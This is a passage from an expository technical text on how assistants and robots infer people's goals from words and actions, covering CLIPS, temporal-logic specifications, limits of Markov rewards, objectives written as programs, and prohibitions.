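To test CLIPS, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote 30 grid problems and 25 household problems set in the VirtualHome simulator. In each problem, the human takes some actions and gives an instruction, which is often ambiguous or incomplete. In ten of the household problems, she gives more than one instruction, such as "Can you get the plates?" and later "Bring the bowls too!" The assistant then has to help a simulated human finish the task.

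The researchers also had 100 people judge 15 of the grid problems each. Participants ticked the gems they thought likely and the keys or doors the robot should deal with. They earned more for ticking only the right gem than for ticking it along with others.

Two of the rival methods were cut-down versions of CLIPS, one that used only the human's words and one that used only their actions. Two others, called literal listeners, interpreted the words without considering the human's goal. One then satisfied the request in the most efficient way, and the other picked at random from the objects that fit the request. The last rival was GPT-4V, an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images.

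These are the results for the grid. Precision is the share of the assistant's chosen keys and doors that were correct, and recall is the share of the correct ones that it chose. The last two columns give the correlation with the average human judgement:

| | Probability of true gem | Precision | Recall | Plan length (CLIPS = 1) | Correlation, gems | Correlation, help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
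| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 1.26 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 1.68 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Literal, cheapest | – | 0.65 | 0.54 | 1.55 | – | 0.47 |
| Literal, random | – | 0.58 | 0.47 | 1.54 | – | 0.54 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.37 | – | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Human participants | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.85 | – | – | – |

Identifying the true gem every time was impossible because some problems don't contain enough information. CLIPS still chose the right help almost every time, since one action is often best for several gems. It also agreed with the average participant more closely than most participants did. The median participant's correlation with the average was 0.85 for gems and 0.87 for help.

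Combining words and actions helped more in the household problems, which have no human ratings. CLIPS gave the true goal a probability of 0.63, compared with 0.37 from words alone and 0.25 from actions alone. Its recall was perfect, but its precision was 0.87 because it occasionally fetched unneeded items.

The actions-only assistant did badly partly because every assistant in the main comparison stopped learning once it had heard the last instruction. When the researchers let the assistants keep watching, the actions-only version's precision in the grid rose from 0.43 to 0.88, and its plans were only 15 per cent longer than those of the original CLIPS. In the household, its plans were slightly shorter on average than those of a CLIPS that kept watching, largely because of one problem in which CLIPS and the simulated human got stuck reacting to each other. An assistant therefore loses much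 less by ignoring the words if it can watch for long enough.

The simulated human also made the task easier than a real one would, because she followed a joint plan of the kind CLIPS assumes and abandoned it only if a step became impossible or the assistant was clearly not cooperating. In the one grid problem where CLIPS inferred the wrong goal, the human had taken a poor route to the gem she wanted, and CLIPS confidently gave the wrong help. Ying and colleagues had noticed a similar weakness in the 2023 model, which could go wrong if the human stood still for a few turns.

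GPT-4V scored 0.29, barely better than guessing, but this is weak evidence of how well language models understand instructions. The model was a preview version that saw only the last frame of each animation and answered *zero-shot*, without worked examples. It often misread the picture, inventing labels for objects and overlooking which gems were behind which doors, although its reasoning about keys and doors was otherwise consistent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suspected that it would do better with a symbolic description of the grid.

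Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025), in *Theory of Mind in Action*, adapted 16 of the grids and presented them to newer models as text. In 20 scenarios, GPT-4o identified the human's intent 85 per cent of the time when its prompt included seven worked examples and some extra rules, and 50 per cent of the time with a plainer prompt. Human participants identified it 80 per cent of the time. Language models have improved considerably since then, so CLIPS's lead over GPT-4V doesn't show that it would outperform current systems.

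### Related methods

Combining words and actions also helped in a different kind of system. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, simulated a robot that helps somebody cook after hearing a vague wish such as "something sweet and healthy". A language model proposes dishes and scores how well each fits the person's words and actions. In 967 simulated meals, the robot caused an average of 4.9 unnecessary steps per meal when it used both sources and asked no questions. A version that used only actions caused 11.8, and a method that used only dialogue caused 13.4.

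Combining actions and dialogue helped much less with naming the dish. The robot's best guess was right 57.5 per cent of the time with both, 49.8 per cent with actions alone and 56.7 per cent with dialogue alone. The dialogue method also didn't plan ahead, which probably accounts for some of its extra steps. The study is therefore better evidence for the whole system than for the contribution of each source.

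Inferring the plan can also help a robot make out the words. *SIFToM* (Ying, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the person's likely goal and joint plan as a prior for what she said when noise, an accent or a mispronunciation makes her hard to understand. In simulated homes, the method did better than leading speech and language models and came close to human accuracy.

### What CLIPS needs to know in advance

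The hypothesis space of CLIPS is a fixed list of goals, with four in the grid and six or twelve in the household problems. CLIPS checks every goal, plan and summary in turn, which becomes impractical as their number grows. Methods that propose new goals as they run, like that of Ghose and colleagues, don't need a fixed list.

The robot also treats all goals as equally likely at the start of each problem, so it begins with no knowledge of the person it is helping. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) describes a method that learns a user's preferences from a few of her past demonstrations and applies them to vague instructions in new scenes. In CLIPS, such preferences could be built into the prior over goals.

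The robot's knowledge of the world is also written by hand, in a planning language that specifies every object, every action and the effects of each action. The robot always sees the full state. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also chose the salient actions by hand and tailored the planning methods to each domain to make them fast and reliable enough. In a real kitchen, a robot would first have to work out which objects are there and what happens when it moves them.

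The speaker model covers only some of the things people say. A summary lists actions that somebody will take, so it suits instructions such as "pass me the red key". It can't represent a prohibition like "don't open the red door" or a description like "the blue gem is worthless", even though the robot could learn a lot about the goal from either.

CLIPS also never asks questions. Its rule for choosing actions compares the costs of different ways to help but leaves out what the robot could learn before committing. If the human is equally likely to want either of two gems behind different doors, CLIPS opens the door with the lower expected cost, even when she is there and could tell it which gem she wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose adding questions and other ways of gathering information, and the cooking robot of Ghose and colleagues can already ask. A robot could also act in ways that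 make the person's next move more revealing. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) develops this idea for actions alone and leaves combining it with language to future work.

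## Objectives as weighted features, goal states or temporal logic

An agent can learn an objective only if its designer has given it a way to represent that objective. CLIPS represents a person's objective as a set of end states, while the robots in the order and mushroom models represent it as weights on features. Neither form suits every command. Suppose a person tells a household robot, "Water the plants, then lock up, and never leave the tap running." The person has given it two jobs, set their order and ruled out one thing throughout.

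### Weighted features

With weighted features, the robot has a list of features, such as whether the plants are watered, whether the door is locked and how many minutes the tap runs unattended. It infers positive weights for the first two and a negative weight for the third. Each new remark shifts the weights a little, so the estimate is easy to update. The weights also apply in new situations, such as a house the robot has never seen.

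If the list of features doesn't include taps, no set of weights can represent the prohibition. In the simulations with missing features, robots treated good orders as mistakes. The designer could avoid the problem by giving the robot the raw state instead of features, but then a great many reward functions will fit the same few demonstrations.

Hwang and colleagues use language to narrow these down. In their task, a robot arm carries a mug of coffee past a table, a laptop and a person. Nineteen numbers describe the state, including the position and rotation of the robot's hand. When the instruction is "Stay away from the laptop", GPT-4o marks each number as relevant or irrelevant, producing a *mask*. A neural network then learns a reward function from demonstrations paired with instructions. Its training minimises the sum of two terms:

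total loss = IRL loss + λ · masking loss

The IRL loss measures how badly the reward function explains the demonstrations. To compute the masking loss, the method adds random noise to one number that GPT-4o marked irrelevant at a time and measures how much the reward changes. The constant λ sets the weight of this second term. The masking loss only discourages the network from using those numbers, so the demonstrations can still outweigh a wrong mask. Setting the numbers to zero would be simpler, but the network would lose useful information whenever GPT-4o made a mistake.

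The demonstrations also help clarify vague instructions. If the person says only "Stay away", GPT-5 compares her demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points. If her path bends away from the table, GPT-5 can expand the instruction to "Stay away from the table".

The simulated people liked, disliked or ignored each of five features, which gives 242 possible preferences. The masked method was up to 15 per cent better than earlier language-conditioned methods at picking the better of two trajectories. To match it, a version without masks needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average, and the version that set numbers to zero needed up to 33 per cent more. For a test on a real robot arm, two experts recorded 1,200 demonstrations. Without further training, the masked method's chosen trajectories fell short of the best available ones by 44.8 per cent less than those of the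 version without masks, or by 59.4 per cent less when the masks were perfect.

With vague instructions, GPT-5's suggestions included the right clarification 76.4 per cent of the time. The clarified instructions also led to better masks. Of the numbers that GPT-4o marked as relevant, 71 per cent really were, up from 53 per cent with the vague originals. But the share of relevant numbers that it marked fell slightly, from 91 to 88 per cent, probably because a wrong clarification can hide the object that matters. The test was also easy, because each simulated person cared about her distance from only one of three objects, and the researchers trained the reward models on the most accurate of five rounds of clarification.

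A mask can only select from the 19 numbers, so if the person minds the noise of the arm, the robot still cannot learn this. The network also scores each moment separately and adds up the scores, so it could not learn from the holiday command that the plants come before the door unless the state recorded whether they had been watered.

### Goal states

The goal-state version of the command is "plants watered, door locked, tap off". This form suits planning because a planner can search for the most efficient sequence of actions that reaches the goal and stop when it gets there. It also simplifies inference, because an agent like CLIPS only has to compare the goals on its list.

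However, every route to the goal counts as a success. The robot could lock up before watering the plants, or leave the tap running all afternoon and turn it off at the end. Breaking a vase on the way would make no difference either, unless the designer had included the vase in the goal.

A goal also doesn't rank failures. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a grid world with a goal square and a fire. An agent that walks into the fire and an agent that never moves both miss the goal, but most people would much prefer the second.

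### Eventually, always and until

*Linear temporal logic* (LTL), which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977, states conditions on a whole trajectory. Its formulas combine propositions that are true or false at each moment, using "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and operators for time:

- F p, "eventually p", holds if p is true now or at some later moment.
- G p, "always p", holds if p is true now and at every later moment.
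- p U q, "p until q", holds if q becomes true at some point and p is true at every moment before that.

Let w mean that the robot has watered the plants, l that it has locked up and t that the tap is running unattended. The command then becomes:

F l ∧ (¬l U w) ∧ G ¬t

The robot must eventually lock up, must not lock up until it has watered the plants, and must never leave the tap running. The formula doesn't need a separate F w, because "until" already requires the watering to happen.

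The table compares the three forms on four things the robot might do. The weights are invented: 2 for watering the plants, 2 for locking up and −0.1 for each minute the tap runs unattended.

| What the robot does | Weighted features | Goal state | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waters the plants, then locks up | 4 | Reached | Satisfied |
| Locks up, then waters the plants | 4 | Reached | Violated |
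| Waters and locks up, but leaves the tap on for ten minutes | 3 | Reached | Violated |
| Waters the plants and forgets to lock up | 2 | Missed | Violated |

Only the formula separates the first row from all the others, but it treats the other three as equally bad. The weighted features distinguish degrees of failure, but they also put a price on the tap. A robot with these weights would leave it running for ten minutes if that gained more than 1 elsewhere, although the speaker said "never". (Prohibitions as hard constraints come up again below.)

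*Signal temporal logic* (STL) is a related language for measured quantities and deadlines. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues, 2026) explains that each trajectory has a *robustness* value, which is positive if the trajectory satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it, and whose size shows by how much. For an "always" rule, the robustness is that of the worst moment, so a robot told to keep away from a pond is scored on its closest approach, even if it stays far away most of the time.

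### What a reward on the current state can't express

A *Markov* reward function depends only on the current state and action, not on what happened earlier. Whether it can express "water, then lock up" depends on what the state records. If the robot can see whether the soil is dry, the designer can penalise locking the door while the soil is dry. But suppose its sensors can't tell wet soil from dry or a locked door from an unlocked one, and it has time for two actions. Watering earns r_w, locking earns r_l, and the second reward is multiplied by γ, where γ is between 0 and 1.

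Watering and then locking has to be better than doing the same jobs in reverse:

r_w + γ · r_l > r_l + γ · r_w

This requires r_w to be greater than r_l. But watering and then locking also has to be better than watering twice:

r_w + γ · r_l > r_w + γ · r_w

This requires r_l to be greater than r_w, so no pair of rewards can satisfy both conditions.

Abel and colleagues prove that some tasks have no Markov reward function, whether a task is defined as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. One example is "always move the same direction" on a grid, where any of the four directions will do. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) contains a short proof. If going north everywhere and going east everywhere are both optimal, then north and east are both optimal actions in every square. A policy that goes north from some squares and east from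 others is therefore optimal too, even though it doesn't always move the same direction.

Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small worlds, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every experimental setting they tried, some sets had no suitable reward function. In a finite world, an efficient algorithm can find a suitable reward function or show that none exists. But a task may have a suitable reward function in each of two worlds and none that works in both, so reward functions don't always carry over to new worlds, though they usually do so better than policies.

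The usual remedy is to give the robot a memory. A designer can turn an LTL formula into an *automaton*, a machine that changes state as events happen. For the holiday command, four states are enough: nothing done yet, plants watered, both jobs done in order, and rule broken. If the tap runs unattended, or the robot locks up too early, the automaton moves to the "rule broken" state and stays there. The reward can then depend on the automaton's state, so it is Markov again once the planner includes that state in its description of the world. Researchers call an automaton that gives out rewards this way a *reward machine*. The drawback is a larger planning problem, because each state of the world may now occur with several states of the automaton.

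### Inferring a formula

A formula is an objective, so an agent can keep a probability distribution over formulas. *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method for doing this, and *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) extended it. The method considers only formulas made of three parts: conditions that must always hold, jobs that the robot must eventually do, and pairs of jobs that it must do in a certain order. The holiday command fits this template. The designer lists the possible conditions and jobs in advance, and the robot infers which of them belong in the formula.

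The evidence is demonstrations rather than commands. If a demonstration satisfies a formula, the demonstration's likelihood under that formula doubles with each requirement in the formula. The reasoning is that a teacher with no rule about the order of two jobs would do the first one first about half the time, whereas a teacher with the rule would always do so. A stricter formula therefore becomes more probable relative to a looser one with every demonstration that satisfies both, until a demonstration violates the stricter one.

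This likelihood doesn't account for how easily a teacher could have broken the rule. If the water supply is off, every demonstration will comply with the tap rule by accident, yet each one still doubles the odds on the rule. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) instead adapts a form of IRL that accounts for how actions change the world. A direct calculation would take time exponential in the length of the demonstrations, but the paper's algorithm avoids this.

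The prior determines how far the robot generalises from what it has seen. Shah and colleagues gave each candidate "always" condition a prior probability of 0.8, which favours objectives that include most of the possible conditions. After one demonstration in which nobody leaves the tap running, the probability of the tap condition rises to 0.89. With a prior of 0.1, the same demonstration would raise it only to 0.18, and four such demonstrations would be needed to raise it above one half.

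A robot that has heard the rule in words has a similar problem. "Never leave the tap running" could apply to the kitchen tap or to every tap, and it could hold until the owner comes home or permanently. If the owner would have used the same words in each case, the robot can only choose between the formulas for these meanings by their prior probabilities.

Shah and colleagues compared three priors over the order of jobs. The first allows only one fixed sequence, so it can't represent a task in which some jobs may come in any order. The second allows several independent sequences. The third allows branching orders and favours long chains. In a simulation where an agent had to visit four places in a fixed order, the third prior recovered more of the order than the second from a few demonstrations. With more data, the second recovered the exact formula, but the third still had not after 30 demonstrations.

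They also recorded six people laying a dinner table a total of 71 times. The true rules were to place every piece the meal required, to keep clear of the centrepiece, and to put down the large plate before the small plate and the small plate before the bowl. With the second prior, the true formula was always among the five most probable. With the third, the most probable formula after all 71 demonstrations included an extra rule that the fork must come before the spoon. Only four demonstrations broke this rule, and the researchers had set the penalty so that one exception cancelled the support of four that complied. The learner had inferred a requirement from a habit, and the teacher could have corrected this by saying that the order of the cutlery didn't matter.

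### Planning with several formulas

Shah, Li and Shah (2019), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, studied what a robot should do while several formulas are still possible. They note that the uncertainty can come from instructions in natural language as well as from demonstrations. A robot can plan for the most likely formula alone, or it can give each formula φ a score of 1 if a trajectory satisfies it and −1 if not, and maximise the average:

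Σ P(φ) · score(φ)

This criterion, called *minimum regret*, corresponds to acting on the posterior mean in the order model. A compromise is to keep only the most likely formulas, up to a chosen total probability.

In their dinner-table test, 25 formulas were still possible after 30 demonstrations, and the true one was only the fourth most likely. The researchers ran 20,000 simulations for each way of planning:

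| Formulas used in planning | Runs that broke a true rule | Different placement orders | Automaton states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely one | 10,080 | 10,215 | 193 |
| Three most likely | 13 | 4,882 | 353 |
| Four most likely | 5 | 4,253 | 449 |
| All 25, weighted by probability | 3 | 1,962 | 3,025 |

The most likely formula lacked one of the true rules about order, so a robot that relied on it made errors about half the time. Adding only two more formulas removed nearly all the errors. This was possible because the formulas were largely compatible, so the robot could obey almost every candidate rule at once and lose only some freedom in the order of placement. When formulas conflict, the minimum-regret robot may ignore the less likely ones altogether. In another example, the robot always visited a place that a formula with a probability of 0.8 required it to visit, although two others,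 with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.15, forbade it.

### Translating a sentence into one formula

Most systems that translate language into temporal logic produce a single formula. Lang2LTL, described in *Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2023), does this in three steps. First, GPT-4 picks out the phrases that refer to places, such as "the store on Main Street". The system then matches each phrase to the most similar entry in a map database and replaces it with a letter. Finally, a smaller language model translates the simplified sentence. "Go to A, but only after visiting B" becomes F A ∧ (¬A U B), which has the same structure as the formula for "water the plants, then lock up".

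Because the last step deals only with letters, the system can work in a new city without retraining. It translated 81.83 per cent of commands correctly in 21 new cities. A walking robot using the system interpreted 52 commands correctly in two indoor spaces. Twelve of these were impossible to satisfy, and the planner detected this and stopped. The translation step was less accurate on formulas whose structures were missing from its training data. If the map contains two branches of Starbucks that fit the description equally well, Lang2LTL picks one at random.

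Later systems extend this approach. *T3 Planner* (2025) translates instructions into STL and plans a robot's movements from the result. *ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lets the user set a target accuracy. A language model builds the formula by answering a series of questions. When confidence in an answer is too low, the system uses a second model and then, if necessary, asks the user. It measures confidence by *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses errors on known examples to set a threshold. The accuracy guarantee holds only if new commands resemble those examples. *ClarifySTL* (2026) also clarifies the user's requirements before translating them.

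These methods make the single formula more likely to be right, but the robot still starts planning as if no other reading were possible. Fushimi and colleagues keep the alternatives instead. Their example is "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A". The words "while avoiding A" may apply only to reaching C, or to both options:

- F B ∨ (F C ∧ G ¬A)
- F (B ∨ C) ∧ G ¬A

The ten-second limit applies to every operator. The first formula allows the robot to cross A on its way to B, but the second does not. The method uses a grammatical parser to produce several analyses of the sentence and converts each into a formula. It then merges duplicate formulas, adding up their scores, and divides each score by the total to get a probability. The user can compare the resulting trajectories and choose the one she meant. The researchers have tried this on a small set of representative sentences,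 but not with users.

The scores measure only how plausible each analysis is as grammar, but an agent that keeps both formulas can later take account of what the speaker is likely to want. Suppose the parser gives the first formula a score of 0.6 and the second a score of 0.4, and A is a newly planted flower bed. If the agent treats the scores as likelihoods and thinks it nine times as probable that the speaker wants the robot to keep off the flowers whichever route it takes, the probability of the second formula is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.06), or about 0.86. A system that had kept only the highest-scoring formula would drive through the flower bed whenever that was the quickest way to B.

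## Objectives as programs

A household robot hears, "Sort the post, but put anything urgent on my desk unless I am away." A temporal-logic formula could cover one particular morning, with a clause for each letter, but tomorrow's post will be different. It is easier to write the objective as a program that takes a record of the robot's day and returns a score:

```
score(day):
    total = 0
    for each letter in the day's post:
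        if urgent(letter) and not away(owner, day):
            place = the owner's desk
        else:
            place = the tray of the person on the envelope
        if the letter ends the day in that place:
            total = total + 1
    return total
```

If four letters arrive, one of them urgent, and the robot puts them all in the right trays, it scores 3 when the owner is at home and 4 when she is away. The loop works for any number of letters, and the count gives partial credit for an unfinished job. The function "urgent" is separate code, so the robot can reuse it when the owner asks to hear her urgent messages at breakfast. A robot with weighted features could do as well only if its designer had already thought of the feature "letters in the right place". When the objective is a program, it includes that feature's definition, so the robot can infer it.

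The owner also didn't say what the robot should do with urgent letters while she is away. The program above treats them like any other letter, but she may have wanted the robot to phone her about them.

### The goals people invent

To study human goals as programs, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *Goals as reward-producing programs*, asked people to invent single-player games in a simulation of a child's bedroom full of toys. They translated 98 of the games by hand into a small programming language. Each program lists events to watch for, such as a ball landing in the bin, and rules for scoring them.

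People built their games largely from the same parts. The researchers counted 126 different structures, ignoring which objects were involved. The five most common made up 47.5 per cent of all occurrences, and three of those five combine into a simple game of throwing a ball into a bin. But half of the structures appeared only once. A fixed list of goals would probably miss many of the unusual ones, whereas a language for combining parts can express goals that its designer never thought of.

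Davidson and colleagues also built a generator that recombines and alters programs to produce new games resembling the human ones. A hundred other people rated human and generated games without knowing which were which. They rated generated games of a familiar type about the same as human games, but generated games of types that no participant had invented scored 1.4 points lower for human-likeness on a five-point scale. The researchers suggest using their programs as a prior for goal inference but have not yet tried it.

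These games were a favourable sample, because every participant had to include a scoring system. According to the 2024 preprint, the researchers also left out six games that were unclear or under-specified and two that were too complex. They concede that a goal like "I want to do well in school" has no obvious program.

### A prior over endless programs

There is no longest program, since anyone can add another condition to the one above. With g for the program, and again assuming conditional independence, the posterior is:

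P(g | words, behaviour) ∝ P(words | g) · P(behaviour | g) · P(g)

The prior P(g) can't give infinitely many programs the same probability, because the probabilities must sum to one. A *simplicity prior* gives shorter programs more probability, for instance by halving it for every extra bit of length. This also penalises programs that merely memorise the data. For example, a program that awards a point for every letter that ends up exactly where yesterday's letters did would fit yesterday's data perfectly but be useless for sorting today's letters.

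In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) infer programs for a person's whole behaviour rather than her objective. They cite a theoretical argument for a prior that favours shorter programs. Ray Solomonoff showed that if a predictor gives shorter programs more weight, its expected total error has a limit that depends on the length of the shortest program that generates the data.

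The prior affects how much evidence an exception needs. Suppose "unless I am away" adds three bits to the program, so the prior odds on the version with the exception are 1 to 8. The robot watches the owner's partner sort the post, and he puts each letter in the correct place 80 per cent of the time. Each urgent letter that he puts in a tray while the owner is away multiplies the odds on the exception by 0.8/0.2, or 4. After two such letters the odds are 2 to 1. Letters that arrive while she is at home do not change the odds.

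The owner's words can resolve the uncertainty faster. If she would mention the exception one time in five when she wants it and one time in a thousand when she doesn't, hearing her mention it once moves the odds that she wants it from 1:8 to 25:1.

### Suggesting candidates and weighing them

A simplicity prior favours some programs over others, but the agent still can't score them all. CLIPS avoided this difficulty by working through a fixed list of goals. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, instead combined a quick source of guesses with a slower check. They used a game called Block Words, in which an observer watches somebody stack lettered blocks and tries to guess the word she is spelling. After each move, their model does three things:

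1. It completes the partial words on the table. If the blocks spell "ink", it may guess "pink".
2. It uses inverse planning to work out how sensible the moves so far would be for each guess. A player who wanted "pink" would not put a T on top of the P, so that move makes "pink" much less likely.
3. It keeps a few guesses, chosen at random in proportion to their weights, and waits for the next move.

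The weight of a new guess is the joint probability of the guessed goal and the observed moves, divided by the probability that the guesser would suggest that goal. Without the division, a goal would gain support just because the guesser suggests it often.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the model with 100 people on 16 towers, each allowing between 145 and 807 English words. The version that kept only two guesses matched people's answers best, with an overlap of 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. Exact inference over every possible word scored 0.31, and guessing without the check scored between 0.30 and 0.32. The overlap between random halves of the participants was 0.44. The margins are small, and the researchers had tuned the model to the same answers. But the two-guess model also made some of the same mistakes as people, such as continuing to guess "custom" after a misleading start.

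Block Words used a simple model of letter sequences to guess goals. When the goals are programs, a large language model can be used instead, because it is trained on a great deal of code and ordinary language. *From Word Models to World Models* (2023) proposes a similar approach to understanding sentences. A language model translates them into a probabilistic programming language, and Bayesian inference then uses the resulting programs.

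### If the true program is never suggested

The agent divides all the probability among the programs the language model generates, so a program the model never generates gets none, even if it has a high prior and fits the evidence perfectly.

In the post example, the language model might suggest only two programs. Program A puts letters from the bank on the desk, and program B puts everything in the trays. The partner has sorted ten letters, and each choice has a probability of 0.5 under A, 0.4 under B and 0.8 under the true program. If A and B start out equally likely, the robot now gives A a probability of 0.90. After ten more letters like these, it gives A 0.99. The robot grows surer of the wrong program because it compares A only with B, even though the first ten choices are 110 times as probable under the true program as under A.

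The robot could detect the problem by checking how well its top-ranked program fits the sorter's choices, not just whether it fits better than the others. When each letter can go in two places, a probability of 0.5 is no better than chance. A fit that poor should prompt the robot to ask for more suggestions, although a careless sorter would produce an equally poor fit.

### Recovering programs from demonstrations

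In *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025), a robot observes one to three demonstrations, and a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, writes Python programs that might explain them. Each program takes a list of the objects in a scene and produces goals and constraints for a planner, so it can also be run on a different table with different objects. After the programs are checked, the model uses each program's score and details of where it failed to revise its suggestions for the next round.

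The score depends on whether the demonstration satisfies the program, whether the demonstrator chose a sensible way to satisfy it, and how specific the program is. If somebody keeps a mug upright all the way to a coaster, she probably meant to, because few of the easy ways to move a mug keep it upright. Favoring specific programs counteracts the tendency of a simplicity prior to leave out such requirements.

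The researchers tested the method on simulated tasks of sliding shapes around a table. After three demonstrations, the top-scoring program produced the right behaviour in new scenes 59 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent when the vision-language model worked without the planner's scores. On harder tasks with conditions and counting, whose objectives most need a program, the figures fell to 24 and 14 per cent.

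On a real robot arm, the method found the right program for three of four tasks. Its success rate in new scenes was 42 per cent after one demonstration and 57 per cent after three. Without the planner's scores, the rate after three demonstrations was 10 per cent. Four tasks are too few to support a general success rate. Zandonati and colleagues note that the robot acts on its best program and discards the other candidates. In simulation, the correct program was often among the runners-up. The method matched human participants when its top five programs were counted, though the participants gave only one answer each.

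*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) uses evolutionary search to recover a reward function as code. A language model writes several functions, then revises them using examples of states they score incorrectly. The search keeps the functions that best give high scores to states from expert demonstrations and low scores to states from other behaviour, such as that of an untrained agent.

In BabyAI, a set of grid-world tasks such as fetching objects and opening doors, eight expert demonstrations per task were enough to find functions that perfectly separated the two kinds of state in new data. In a test covering many tasks, an agent trained on the recovered reward succeeded 92 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for an agent trained on the true reward and 31 per cent for an established imitation method with 2,000 demonstrations per task.

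Telling an expert's success from aimless wandering is easier than identifying what the expert was trying to do. The researchers invented a door-matching task so that the language model couldn't have seen it before. On this task, the recovered reward led to a success rate of 35 per cent, against 79 per cent for the true reward. The recovered reward may have rewarded the wrong thing or given the agent too little guidance along the way. The method also struggled when states consisted of long lists of numbers.

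### One program or a distribution

A language model can also write a reward program directly from a command. Sapora and colleagues describe earlier systems that write code from a task description, then check it or improve it by training an agent on it. Such a system ends up with one interpretation of the command, as do the translators that produce a single temporal-logic formula. If its program rewards putting urgent letters in the trays while the owner is away, the system has no second program whose probability could rise when she comes home and complains that nobody phoned her.

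Asking a language model for ten programs instead of one doesn't by itself produce a posterior. If nine use the trays and one makes a phone call, the split reflects how often the model writes each version. To estimate what the owner wants, the agent has to correct for those frequencies and weigh each version by its prior and by how well it explains her words and behaviour. GRACE keeps several programs during its search, but it ranks them by fitness rather than posterior probability and returns only the best.

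Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025) separate translation from inference in *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment*. Participants invented 394 goals for a game in which they launched a ball at bins, conveyor belts and other objects. A language model drafted a scoring program from the description of each goal, and the researchers checked the drafts and corrected any errors.

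To infer a goal from a participant's shots, the method scores all 36,000 combinations of power and angle under each of several candidate goals. It smooths the scores so that near misses get partial credit, then turns them into probabilities with the Boltzmann rule. It picks the goal that makes the actual shots most probable. The candidates always include the true goal and all have the same prior, so the method only has to select the right program from those it is given.

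### Advice about how the world works

A command can be evidence about the world as well as about the speaker's objective. Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, model this kind of advice with simple video games whose rules the player has to discover. Each hypothesis T is a program for a whole game, including what happens when objects collide, what earns points and how to win. With E for the player's experience and L for a message from an earlier player:

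P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) · P(L | T) · P(T)

The agent estimates P(E | T) by replaying its own actions in the imagined game and counting how often the events it saw happen again. It estimates P(L | T) by giving a language model a description of T and computing the probability that the model would write that message as advice. The command "avoid yellow at all cost!" is more likely if yellow objects kill the player, so it raises the probability of games with that rule. The prior favours games with few rules.

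With only five objects, there are more than 10²⁰ possible games. The agent keeps 20 candidates and tries changing one rule at a time. The same language model reads the advice and suggests rules, but its suggestions get half the weight in choosing which change to try. The other half goes to a method that doesn't use the advice, so the agent can still find a rule the language model would never suggest. The paper's test for accepting a change doesn't correct for this preference for rules that match the advice, so advice may count for more than Bayes' rule allows.

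The researchers tested 120 people and the agent on ten games. Advice from earlier human players reduced the median number of attempts from 4 to 2.25 for people and from 2.5 to 1.25 for the agent. When its language model only weighed rules and didn't suggest them, the agent still learned faster than without advice, but it lost about two thirds of the benefit. Much of the benefit therefore came from helping the agent find good hypotheses. The agent learned less from human messages than from those its own language model wrote, partly because people included strategies and analogies ("orange is like terminator") that its game programs can't represent.

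About 11 per cent of the human messages contained errors. In one game, a person and a model that had received a message wrongly calling green blocks dangerous avoided them completely for the first three episodes, while other players touched them five times on average. They therefore missed the experience that would have corrected the mistake. The model is especially vulnerable to bad advice because P(L | T) is the probability that somebody who believes T would write the message, and the agent assumes that belief is true. Colas and colleagues suggest that future models should judge how reliable advice is. To do so within the Bayesian framework, an agent would need separate variables for the rules of the game and the speaker's beliefs about them.

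## Prohibitions, rules and norms

The warning "avoid yellow at all cost!" was a *prohibition*, a command that rules out actions, states or outcomes. A prohibition leaves the listener to choose among everything it doesn't exclude, and it is often unclear how much that is. Suppose a household robot picks up a vase to dust the shelf underneath, and its owner calls out, "Don't touch that!" Her words leave three things open:

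- The *scope* of the rule. It may cover this vase, every vase or everything fragile in the house.
- Its *strength*. It may be absolute, or it may be a cost that the robot can accept for a good enough reason, such as moving the vase away from a fire.
- The *reason* behind it. She may object to the robot handling the vase at all, or only to the vase getting broken.

The robot can treat all three as hidden variables. With u for her words:

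P(scope, strength, reason | u) ∝ P(u | scope, strength, reason) · P(scope, strength, reason)

It has to infer them together because they depend on each other. If she is worried about breakages, the rule probably covers the wine glasses too. If the vase belongs to her sister, the rule probably covers her sister's books but not the glasses.

### How far a rule extends

People often teach a rule by giving examples of what breaks it. Suppose a narrow rule forbids 4 kinds of act, and a broad rule forbids 16, including the same 4. If a teacher draws her examples at random from the forbidden acts, any particular kind has a probability of 1/4 under the narrow rule and 1/16 under the broad one. For three examples that all fit the narrow rule, the ratio of the likelihoods is:

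(1/4)³ / (1/16)³ = 64

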